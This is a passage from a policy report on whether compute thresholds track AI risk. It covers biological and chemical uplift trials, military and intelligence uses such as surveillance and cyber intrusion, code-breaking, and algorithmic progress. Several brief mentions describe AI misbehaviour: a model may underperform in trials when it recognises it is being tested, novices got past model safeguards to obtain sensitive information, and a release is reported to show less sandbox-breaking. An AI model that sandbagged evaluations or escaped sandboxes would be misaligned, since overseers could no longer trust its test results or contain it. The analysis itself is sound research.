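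Developers can also spend more compute on training to save compute on inference. They do this by training a smaller model on more data than would be optimal if only training compute mattered. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that about 16 times more training compute could cut inference compute fivefold. Companies that serve millions of users have good reason to make this trade, so extra inference compute may improve their models more than it would improve models designed to minimize training compute.

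Newer estimates are in the same range. According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, 10 times more inference often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training does. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared models on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions. To score 70 per cent, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million.

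Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude) for a tenth of the training, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. The gap in compute is probably even smaller, because models trained with less compute tend to have fewer parameters and so use less compute per token. If the smaller models had a third of the parameters, they would need only about five times the inference compute. The comparison is at best a rough guide, because it also covers models from different developers and dates.

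How well inference compute can substitute for training compute also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained five times as much from each extra token on a scientific programming test, but the smaller one gained more on a test of using tools to serve customers. Larger models generally had the advantage on harder tests, which suggests that inference compute is a weaker substitute when tasks are hardest.

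Reinforcement learning complicates the comparison, because it often works by teaching a model to make good use of longer attempts. Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) considers the evidence thin, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis and training methods have probably improved since then. Epoch AI agrees that extra inference is often cheaper for tasks a model can already sometimes do. But reinforcement learning can also enable a model to do tasks that no amount of inference would have solved before.

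Developers can also use inference compute to create training data. They can have a model work on problems for a long time, keep the best solutions and train the next model to produce them more quickly. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences of inference scaling depend heavily on whether developers use it this way or only to serve customers.

### A threshold with two dimensions

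Training and inference compute are partly interchangeable, so many combinations of the two can give the same success rate, and no single amount of training compute corresponds to a capability threshold. A user can make up for less training with more inference, but according to Epoch AI this works only over a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude. A model with too little training fails however much inference compute it uses, as Sonnet 4.5 seems to on "The Last Ones", and even a very well-trained model needs some minimum number of tokens to carry out a 32-step attack.

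How a developer or state would want to balance training and inference compute depends on how often it expects to use the capability. Suppose the example model can do a task with a million tokens, or 2 × 10^17 FLOP. A model trained with a tenth of the compute can also do it, but needs 25 times as much inference compute. The smaller model saves 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP in training and uses an extra 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP per task, so it uses less compute overall up to about 1.7 million tasks. An intelligence service with a few dozen important targets would be far below that number, while one processing millions of messages a day would quickly pass it and use less compute overall with the larger model.

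Each capability test is one point on this chart, so its result means little without the token budget. The definitions in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, as quoted in the first section, describe what a model can do but not how much inference it may use. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing over a wide range of budgets, because small ones show what poorly funded attackers could do and large ones show what a well-funded state might achieve. But AISI's 50-million-token tests cost only about $10 per attempt, which almost any criminal group with access to the model could already afford.

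## Where do biological and chemical weapons risks fall on the compute scale?

No one has identified an amount of training compute above which AI starts to add to the risk of biological or chemical weapons. Evaluators can't test for this risk as directly as they can for cyber-attacks, because they can't let anyone build a weapon to find out whether a model helped. Instead, they use written plans, exam-style questions and harmless laboratory work, and the results conflict.

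### Language models and sequence models

The risk comes from two very different kinds of AI model. Biology is a small part of the text used to train general language models, such as Claude and GPT, so most of their training compute goes to other subjects. But these models explain things in plain language and answer follow-up questions, so the main worry is that they could help someone with little scientific training make a weapon.

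Sequence models are trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They learn which sequences occur in nature, and scientists use them to predict what a protein will do or to propose new proteins. The worry is that they could help experts design something new, although they can't teach a beginner how to work in a laboratory.

The same FLOP count therefore has different implications for a language model and a biological sequence model. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and would be a poor science assistant today. A biological sequence model trained with that much compute would be large for its kind, with all of the compute devoted to biology.

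### The first stronger safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections than any earlier Anthropic model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them. Separate programs called classifiers monitored conversations in real time and blocked a narrow class of weapons-related help. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems.

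Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for known weapons, but it had not established that the model had done so. Some of the evidence came from trials described in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts scored the plans written with Opus 4 much higher and found substantially fewer critical failures in them. Within a year, Claude had also gone from below to above expert level on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about solving laboratory problems. Anthropic's only laboratory evidence was a 2024 pilot with eight people, which found no benefit from Claude, though the tasks were basic and both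 groups did surprisingly well.

OpenAI took the same step soon afterwards. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the company expected some successors to the o3 model to reach its High level for biological risk. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in July and the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in August.

Neither company has published the training compute of these models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 forecast, cites estimates that about 30 public models had exceeded 10^25 FLOP by April of that year, and that two of those had exceeded 10^26. So a model could be well past 10^25 FLOP without its developer seeing a need for stronger biological safeguards. Nor did the OpenAI models trained with the most compute always reach the High level first. In February 2025, under an earlier version of its framework, the company rated GPT-4.5 a medium risk for biological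 and chemical weapons. GPT-5 got a higher rating than GPT-4.5, though it very likely took less compute to train.

Developers are still adjusting how much biology their models block. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of blocked biology requests to Claude Fable 5 by about 85 per cent, but continued to block work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions.

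### What the uplift trials found

Uplift is how much a model improves what people can do, usually compared with having only the internet. An early trial by the research organisation RAND, using models from the summer of 2023, assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial found no significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were.

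Newer models help novices a great deal with biology work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult problems from eight sets of tests. Novices who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't using them to their full potential. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

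AISI found that non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group using the internet. Odds differ from probability, so if 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54 per cent in the group with the model.

The largest laboratory trial found much less benefit from AI models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that modelled making a virus, using one that does not cause disease. One group had only the internet, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the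 three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of that group reached each of 21 steps out of the 22 that the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These figures fit a small benefit best, but they are also consistent with no benefit or a doubling.

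The computer-based study and the laboratory trial used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Differences in training compute therefore can't explain why one found a fourfold gain and the other found no clear effect. The results differed because of the task, and perhaps because of how well participants used the models. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of participants with access to models never uploaded an image to them, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

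Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran the largest planning study, with 527 participants who had limited scientific training. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some participants wrote a plan with an unreleased model, others wrote one without it, and a third group wrote one without it and then revised it with the model's help. Experts scored the plans without knowing how each was written. The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant, equaled at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans.

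Only radiological weapons met that test. Of the four areas, the model provided the least uplift in biology. In chemistry, experts judged that 69 per cent of the model-assisted plans they assessed contained expert-level instruction, but the plans were not materially better overall. The test is strict because a model that helps only with revising a plan would not meet it. In chemistry, the model did improve the non-scientific parts of revised plans. Amazon added safeguards against radiological misuse, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the limits.

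In November 2026, the AI company Reflection published a small trial testing whether its model Beam would help novices more than Kimi K3, which anyone can already download. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), participants planned on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, and experts' criteria covered 14 areas. The results were not statistically significant and included one large outlier. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the evidence does not establish this. The trial could have failed to find a difference because both models help, because neither does, or because it had too few participants.

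Trials may also miss some of what newer models can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds biological uplift ambiguous and uneven across model generations, and warns that a model may underperform in a trial if it recognises that it is being tested. Scores on the VCT have kept rising, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent in September 2026, compared with an expert average of 22 per cent. But the laboratory trial makes it unclear how much a high-scoring model would help a novice.

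### Experts and well-funded teams

Trials with novices are weak evidence of what a state could gain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that states may get less relative benefit because they already have capable specialists. A modest improvement could still matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with its own data, automated laboratories and trained staff.

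Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is meant for teams like these. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes a defensive exercise in which five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the five teams included a specialist in plant disease. Those two teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell them apart from the others. This is some of the best evidence that a model can replace scarce expertise, though five teams are too few for the evidence to be strong.

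In other tests of the same model, biology experts gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. The outside reviewers at MCNAIR objected that the decision on novel weapons rested largely on such judgements, possibly from fewer than ten experts. This criticism seems fair, especially for chemistry, where one expert's score could change the overall result.

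Anthropic's assessment of the newest model, Mythos 5.2, includes another 16-hour exercise (thezvi quotes the assessment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. The model's poor judgement about which ideas are new or important still limits what experts can do with it.

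### The 10^23 FLOP threshold

The US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a separate reporting threshold for biological sequence models. As Heim and Koessler quote it, the rule covered any model trained "using primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the order's threshold for other models. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 100 H100 chips could reach 10^23 operations in about a month. Reaching the general threshold in the same time would take 100,000 chips.

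The lower threshold made sense because sequence models use all their compute on biology. But it applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data, so a developer could mix a large amount of biological data with even more ordinary text and be subject to the higher threshold instead. The order also had no lower threshold for models trained on chemical data.

The table compares the training compute of five sequence models with the threshold. The figures for Evo, xTrimoPGLM and Evo 2 come from multiplying parameters by training tokens, as in the first section.

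| Model | Parameters | Training compute | Compared with 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold (2021) | 130 million | At most 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP | At least 270 times lower |
| xTrimoPGLM (2023) | 100 billion | About 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 times higher |
| Evo (2024) | 7 billion | 1–2 × 10^22 FLOP | 5 to 10 times lower |
| ESM3, largest version (2024) | 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP | 11 times higher |
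| Evo 2, largest version (2025) | 40 billion | About 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 22 times higher |

At least three sequence models have therefore exceeded the threshold. Heim and Koessler knew of only one estimated to have done so by July 2024. Even Evo 2 used less than a quarter of the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a rule written for language models would not cover it.

Compute seems to be a poor guide to which biological design tools deserve attention. RoseTTAFold, a popular scientific tool for predicting protein shapes, was trained in four weeks on eight chips. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) puts the training cost at about $10,000 and argues that controls on compute are impractical for models this cheap.

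In a more striking case, scientists used fine-tuned versions of Evo and Evo 2 to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of them, and 16 worked, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. One of the two models was well below the threshold, even though designing a working viral genome is the sort of ability the threshold might have been expected to catch. The work still needed expert researchers and extensive laboratory testing, so it is stronger evidence about what a capable laboratory can do than about what novices can do.

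Smaller models may also come to match larger ones. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, with only high-level human guidance, trained a specialised model that outperformed a model 100 times larger, recently published in the journal *Science*. Training a model 100 times smaller than ESM3 on the same data would take about 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold.

This example also makes the two kinds of model harder to separate. A general model that can build and run sequence models could let people without specialist training use them. Outside testers have started to check for this. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of whether OpenAI's model could design proteins with biological AI tools and train such tools from published research. A FLOP limit that applied only to sequence models would not account for the general model's contribution.

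### Data, skill and materials

A sequence model's training data can matter more than how long it trains. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the model performed poorly on those viruses as a result. Including the genomes would have taken about the same amount of compute.

Some researchers would therefore regulate data instead of compute. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that FLOP limits may not track the risks they are supposed to control. In biology, governments could restrict access to the small share of data that is most useful for making viruses more dangerous, and leave most research unrestricted.

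Data controls would work best for unpublished laboratory results, because governments can't easily withdraw data that thousands of researchers have already copied. Leaving data out of an open-weight model is only a partial safeguard, since someone who has the data could train the model on it later with much less compute than the original training took. A state with its own laboratories can also produce data that no other government controls.

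A broader objection to compute thresholds is that skill and materials are the real obstacles. CSIS notes that a model can give sophisticated laboratory guidance but can't supply biological materials or do the physical work. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues supports this objection. Participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and about 94 per cent still failed to complete the core tasks.

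Anthropic replies that both obstacles are shrinking. Synthetic DNA has become cheaper and standard laboratory kits easier to buy, while models can supply some of the know-how that people used to learn from a mentor. The trial also gives this argument some support. More than half of the group without a model managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. On another task, participants struggled partly because the models often gave wrong technical answers. Better models could fix those errors, but probably not a lack of practice with the equipment. Automation might eventually reduce the need for that practice, and SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol included writing code for a laboratory robot.

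The evidence so far supports the sceptics on novices working alone, but it comes from models more than a year old. The reply to the sceptics is stronger for trained groups, who already have the skills the novices lacked and can use a model to fill gaps. Both need to buy synthetic DNA, so governments can intervene there regardless of the model's compute. The companies that make the DNA can check their customers and the sequences ordered. The US government issued a framework for such screening in 2023, but CSIS reported in 2026 that an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished.

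## Which military and intelligence tasks need large amounts of compute?

Most military uses of AI need less compute than the size of today's data centres might suggest. The main exceptions are tasks that involve processing an enormous amount of material, such as reading a whole country's communications, and tasks where a state can always use another AI agent. For other tasks, an armed force is more likely to lack good data, or permission to use a leading model, than chips.

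| What limits the task | Example | Compute needed to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Power and weight on the device | Recognising targets from a drone | About 0.03% of an H100 chip per drone |
| Access to a leading model | Finding flaws in a target's software | A few chips per attempt |
| Total inference capacity | Reading a country's phone calls | Hundreds to tens of thousands of H100s |
| Data and integration | Identifying submarines by sound | Varies, but extra chips help little |
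| Knowledge of the mathematics | Code-breaking | From one chip to more than the world has |

One operation can run into several of these limits. A spy agency might need only one copy of a strong model to break into a ministry's network, but then need a large data centre to process all the data it stole.

### Small models on a device

A drone that has to recognise a tank must run the recognition model on a chip it can carry and power from its battery, because an enemy can jam its radio link to a distant data centre.

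Such a model can be very small because it does only one job. If it uses 10 billion operations per image and the camera supplies 30 images per second, it needs 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s, or about 0.03 per cent of an H100's peak speed. A million of these drones would together do about as much computing as 300 H100s at full speed.

Training the model also takes little compute. It requires about three times as many operations per image as running the model, so 100 passes through a million labelled pictures would take 3 × 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 could do in about two hours. A real project would use more, since developers train many versions and may start from a larger vision model. But a thousand times as much would still be well below even the 10^23 FLOP threshold that the United States once set for biological models.

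The pictures are harder to get because they have to show the enemy's actual equipment, under camouflage and in bad light, and they go out of date when the enemy changes its equipment or tactics. A country at war collects new footage every day. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication, that Ukraine had shown how to use AI in autonomous drones and adapt it during battle, while the United States was still learning.

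Large language models are much harder to use in the field. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes, the memory of 25 H100s. That much hardware could fit in a headquarters or a warship, but not in a drone. The Cipher Brief reports that the Pentagon's contract with OpenAI gives it access to the company's models only through the cloud, so it can't build them into weapons or sensors. In March 2026, the US Army announced a project to develop AI that works when communications are poor, but the project is still at an early stage.

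### Access to a leading model

Finding an unknown flaw in well-protected software takes a very capable model, but not necessarily many copies of it. In AISI's hardest cyber range, the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. At that price, an intelligence service could make 1,000 attempts on each of 50 important targets for $8.4 million. Planning usually takes even less compute. If a staff officer uses a million tokens to draft a plan with the 100-billion-parameter model from the first section, one H100 can do the computation in about eight minutes.

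The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and helps protect US government networks, already uses a leading model in this way. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, which relays a Financial Times report, describes about six Anthropic engineers working inside the agency to guide its use of Claude Mythos and adapt the model to particular jobs. A person close to the arrangement said Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. It is unclear whether the NSA has used the model in live operations, and the agency would neither confirm nor deny the report. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* also describes the offensive use as reported rather than confirmed.

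Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which draws on the New York Times, reports that the NSA is testing American military networks with Mythos and looking for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The agency was still trying to find out whether the model could break into highly protected foreign networks. There is some evidence that Mythos can find flaws in more than commercial software. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, cites a US official who said that the model had done so in classified American systems during a red-team test, a friendly attack meant to expose weaknesses.

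The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which has been trying to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In mid-July 2026 the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later, it told them they didn't have to do so yet. A former senior official compared giving up Mythos entirely to "unilateral disarmament". The dispute was about who may use a model and for what, so more chips would not have settled it.

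A rival without access to the best model may soon have a similar one. Hindustan Times cites American experts who think China is about six months behind, or less, on leading models. The Cipher Brief gives estimates of three to seven months for openly available Chinese models. Even a short delay can matter in cyber operations, because defenders with the newer model can use the time to find and fix flaws. But once the rival has a model, it doesn't need a large stock of compute to use it.

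### Reading a whole country's conversations

Surveillance of a large population needs far more inference compute. Suppose an intelligence service records 100 million people, each of whom speaks for 30 minutes a day. People speak at roughly 150 words per minute, or about 200 tokens:

100 million people × 30 minutes × 200 tokens per minute = 6 × 10^11 tokens per day

A model with 10 billion active parameters takes 2 × 10^10 FLOP to read each token, so reading all the transcripts takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP per day. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed does about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, so the service would need about 350 chips. With a model a hundred times larger, it would need about 35,000.

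This estimate leaves out the compute for transcribing the calls and assumes that the model writes very little about them. It also assumes that the service can process each day's calls overnight. To get results immediately, the service would need enough chips for the busiest hour. The assumption that chips run at 40 per cent of peak speed is more realistic here than it was for agents, because the model mostly reads text instead of generating it.

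The service could also use the small model to screen everything and pass the most interesting 1 per cent to the large one. Each model would need about 350 chips, for a total of 700, which is 98 per cent fewer than running the large model on everything. But the service would miss whatever the small model failed to recognise, such as a coded phrase or an unusual dialect.

Even 35,000 chips is not many by the AI industry's standards. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming that a chip takes three months to go into service. Using the larger model to read every conversation would take about 0.2 per cent of that capacity, or about a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 1, a single data centre that xAI has rented to Anthropic.

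A training threshold could distinguish the two models. If a developer trained each on 15 trillion tokens, the small one would take 9 × 10^23 FLOP, below the AI Act's threshold, and the large one 9 × 10^25, above it. But training compute would be the same whether the service listened to one person or 100 million. After 75 days of reading everything, the service would have used as much compute as the developer used to train the model, and no training threshold would count any of it. The service might never have trained a model itself if it had downloaded one with open weights.

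Once an intelligence service has read every conversation, more chips only let it use a larger model or read everything again. The demand for agents has no such limit, because there is always more software to search for flaws. If each long cyber-attack attempt takes 14 chip-hours, as in the earlier example, the 35,000 chips could run about 60,000 attempts a day, and nine times as many chips could run 540,000. Extra compute is most useful to a state for open-ended work like this, as long as the state has people or software to check and use the results.

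### Code-breaking

In 1995, Goodman and colleagues rejected code-breaking as a reason for limiting supercomputers, and extra hardware alone still does little to break codes. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key, a secret number, can read it. A brute-force search tries half of the possible keys on average before finding the right one, and each extra bit in the key doubles the work. The table assumes that an H100-class chip can test 10 billion keys per second.

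| Key length | Average time on one chip | Average time on 16 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 42 days | 0.2 seconds |
| 80 bits | 1.9 million years | 44 days |
| 128 bits | 5 × 10^20 years | 34 trillion years |

Using all the world's AI chips instead of one lets an attacker break a key about 24 bits longer in the same time. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the keys an attacker could break would get about 1.6 bits longer each year, so a cipher's designer could offset a decade of growth by adding 16 bits to the key.

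A mathematical discovery can save far more computation because it lets the attacker skip most of the work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two improved attacks that researchers found using Mythos Preview. One is on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme for verifying who sent a message. The other is on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. This version scrambles data in seven rounds instead of the ten that AES uses with a 128-bit key. Neither attack affects systems in use.

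Human Progress' *AI model finds new flaws in weakened encryption* reports that the AES attack was 200 to 1,000 times faster than any previous attack by human researchers. That speedup is equivalent to shortening the key by about 8 to 10 bits, or to five to six years of hardware growth at the 2025 rate.

Discovering a cryptographic attack may take little compute. Mythos Preview completed the HAWK research in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Even if the model had run on 1,000 H100s throughout, it would have used less than 10^23 FLOP, under 1 per cent of the AI Act's training threshold. The attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, according to the blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), so anyone with the code can check that it works. The AES result is harder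 to check because it only speeds up an attack that remains impractical.

Some ways of breaking encryption are useless to an attacker because no country could build enough computers to carry them out. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published theoretical attacks on two post-quantum standards, which are encryption methods designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. IBM's Vadim Lyubashevsky said that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall well short of what the attacks require, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

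A separate discovery worried governments more. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that tests of unreleased models had led each company separately to mathematical flaws in some of the cryptographic methods now used online. The flaws do not extend to the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US standards institute. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to switch their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

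On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In a separate advisory to agencies that run national security systems, however, the NSA called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The British government agreed with the American assessment, CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports.

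Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said it would remain "the domain of national security" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). A need for a lot of computing power could explain this, but so could a need for secret methods or access to intercepted traffic, and Whitehouse did not say which applied.

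VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough compute. This could mean that they already know how to break a cipher but need a huge number of chips to do it, in which case only states and companies with large data centres could use the attack. It could also mean that models need more compute to continue the research. The finished attack might then take little compute to run, and if so, anyone who stole it could use it.

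VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it, though it is unclear whether all of them paused. In their statement, OpenAI and Anthropic cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both concerns are reasonable, and the case for continuing depends partly on how quickly defenders can replace the vulnerable systems.

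Whitehouse said that about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, but this can't protect messages that an adversary has already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in order to read it later. If a state decrypted years of stored traffic, it would then need the inference capacity described in the intercept example to read it.

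### Data and integration

Some tasks need information that a state can't produce by computing. A model that identifies submarines by their sound needs recordings of those submarines, and only a navy that has followed them is likely to have many. A model that helps direct a battle needs current reports from sensors and units, in a form it can use. If the reports are late or wrong, using a larger model may only make a bad plan more convincing.

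Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official now at the security company Binary Defense, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle was turning a prototype into something people trust in operations. He said most military AI programmes get stuck because they need clean data, secure systems and clear authority to act, and have to work with older systems never designed for AI.

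China's armed forces probably face some of the same problems, although the state has more power to make companies cooperate. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found that the Chinese military was using DeepSeek's AI to modernise its healthcare infrastructure, according to The Cipher Brief. This shows the military is adopting a commercial Chinese model, but use in healthcare is weak evidence of use in weapons or command systems. A US congressional committee concluded that DeepSeek had built its technology partly on restricted American chips. If so, the military benefits from those chips without buying them.

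Perez cautioned that China also has models it hasn't made public, so comparisons of public models could overstate or understate the gap. Estes thought that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster and has better operational data. An openly available model may already be good enough for a military hospital, but probably not for an attack on a hardened network, given the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on AISI's hardest range.

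### What a nine-to-one advantage is worth

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, makes the strongest case for treating a country's compute stock, all the computing capacity it can use at one time, as a source of national power. Writing for the research organisation Forethought, he estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and argues that this lead is large enough to let it slow the development of leading models for safety reasons. The US lead in models is only a few months, and China could erase much of it by stealing weights or research secrets, but it couldn't steal thousands of data centres.

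Parrack expects the advantage to help in two ways, the first of which is faster research. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. This is close to the square root of 3.5, so he already assumes sharply diminishing returns from extra compute.

The other benefit is more AI labour. With equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China in its economy and armed forces, including several defenders for every Chinese attacker. The ratio could be even higher after both countries set aside compute for research. If China has one unit of compute and the United States nine, and each uses half a unit for research, China has 0.5 left and the United States 8.5, or 17 times as much. If four competing American labs each used half a unit on the same research,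 the ratio would fall to 14.

The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months in models matters little militarily, because armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. Parrack also puts little weight on the lead in models, but argues that the number of chips matters, whereas The Cipher Brief and the experts it quotes emphasise how quickly an armed force can put a model to use.

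A country's total compute is a poor guide to how much its armed forces can use. If China's military could make good use of 9 per cent of the country's compute and the American military only 1 per cent, the two would have the same amount. Private companies own most American compute and are using it for other purposes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in December 2025, split about evenly between research and serving customers. In a crisis, the government would have to persuade or force companies to hand over some of their compute, and the dispute with Anthropic suggests the two sides might not agree on the terms.

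Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. Even if the five leading American labs that Epoch AI tracks controlled the entire American stock and shared it equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much compute as China would have if it pooled all of its own. But pooling would not reduce the American advantage in running finished models, because separate companies can serve the same government.

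The American advantage in computing power might not last, either. If China's stock of computing power tripled every year, as the world's did in 2025, it would reach the present American level in two years. American capacity would be growing too, and export controls are meant to keep China from growing that fast. Hindustan Times cites experts who think China is still several years behind in making advanced chips. But an army that needs five years to integrate AI can't assume that today's ratio will still hold when it finishes.

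The claim about slow adoption seems right for weapons and command systems, but too pessimistic for intelligence work. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by June the press reported that the NSA was using Mythos with help from about six engineers. The agency's targets and tools were already digital, so it had much less to rebuild than an army would. A ninefold advantage in compute will therefore probably matter first in searching for software flaws and analysing intercepts. Parrack's extra defenders can find more flaws, but they still depend on others, such as power companies, to install the fixes.

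In brute-force code-breaking, an attacker with nine times as many chips can break a key only about three bits longer in the same time. China could gain more by stealing a single mathematical result.

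## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

The training compute needed to reach a given capability probably falls by a factor of 2 to 50 each year. The most widely quoted factor is 3, and estimates published in 2025 and 2026 range from 1.6 to 60. This rate largely determines how soon others can train a capability that only a few companies can afford to train at first.

Researchers call this decline algorithmic progress. The term covers anything that produces the same capability with fewer operations, such as a new network design, better training settings or better data. It doesn't cover better chips, which make each operation cheaper without reducing the number needed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" instead, since much of the gain may come from data.

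If a capability needs C0 FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it needs:

C(t) = C0 / r^t

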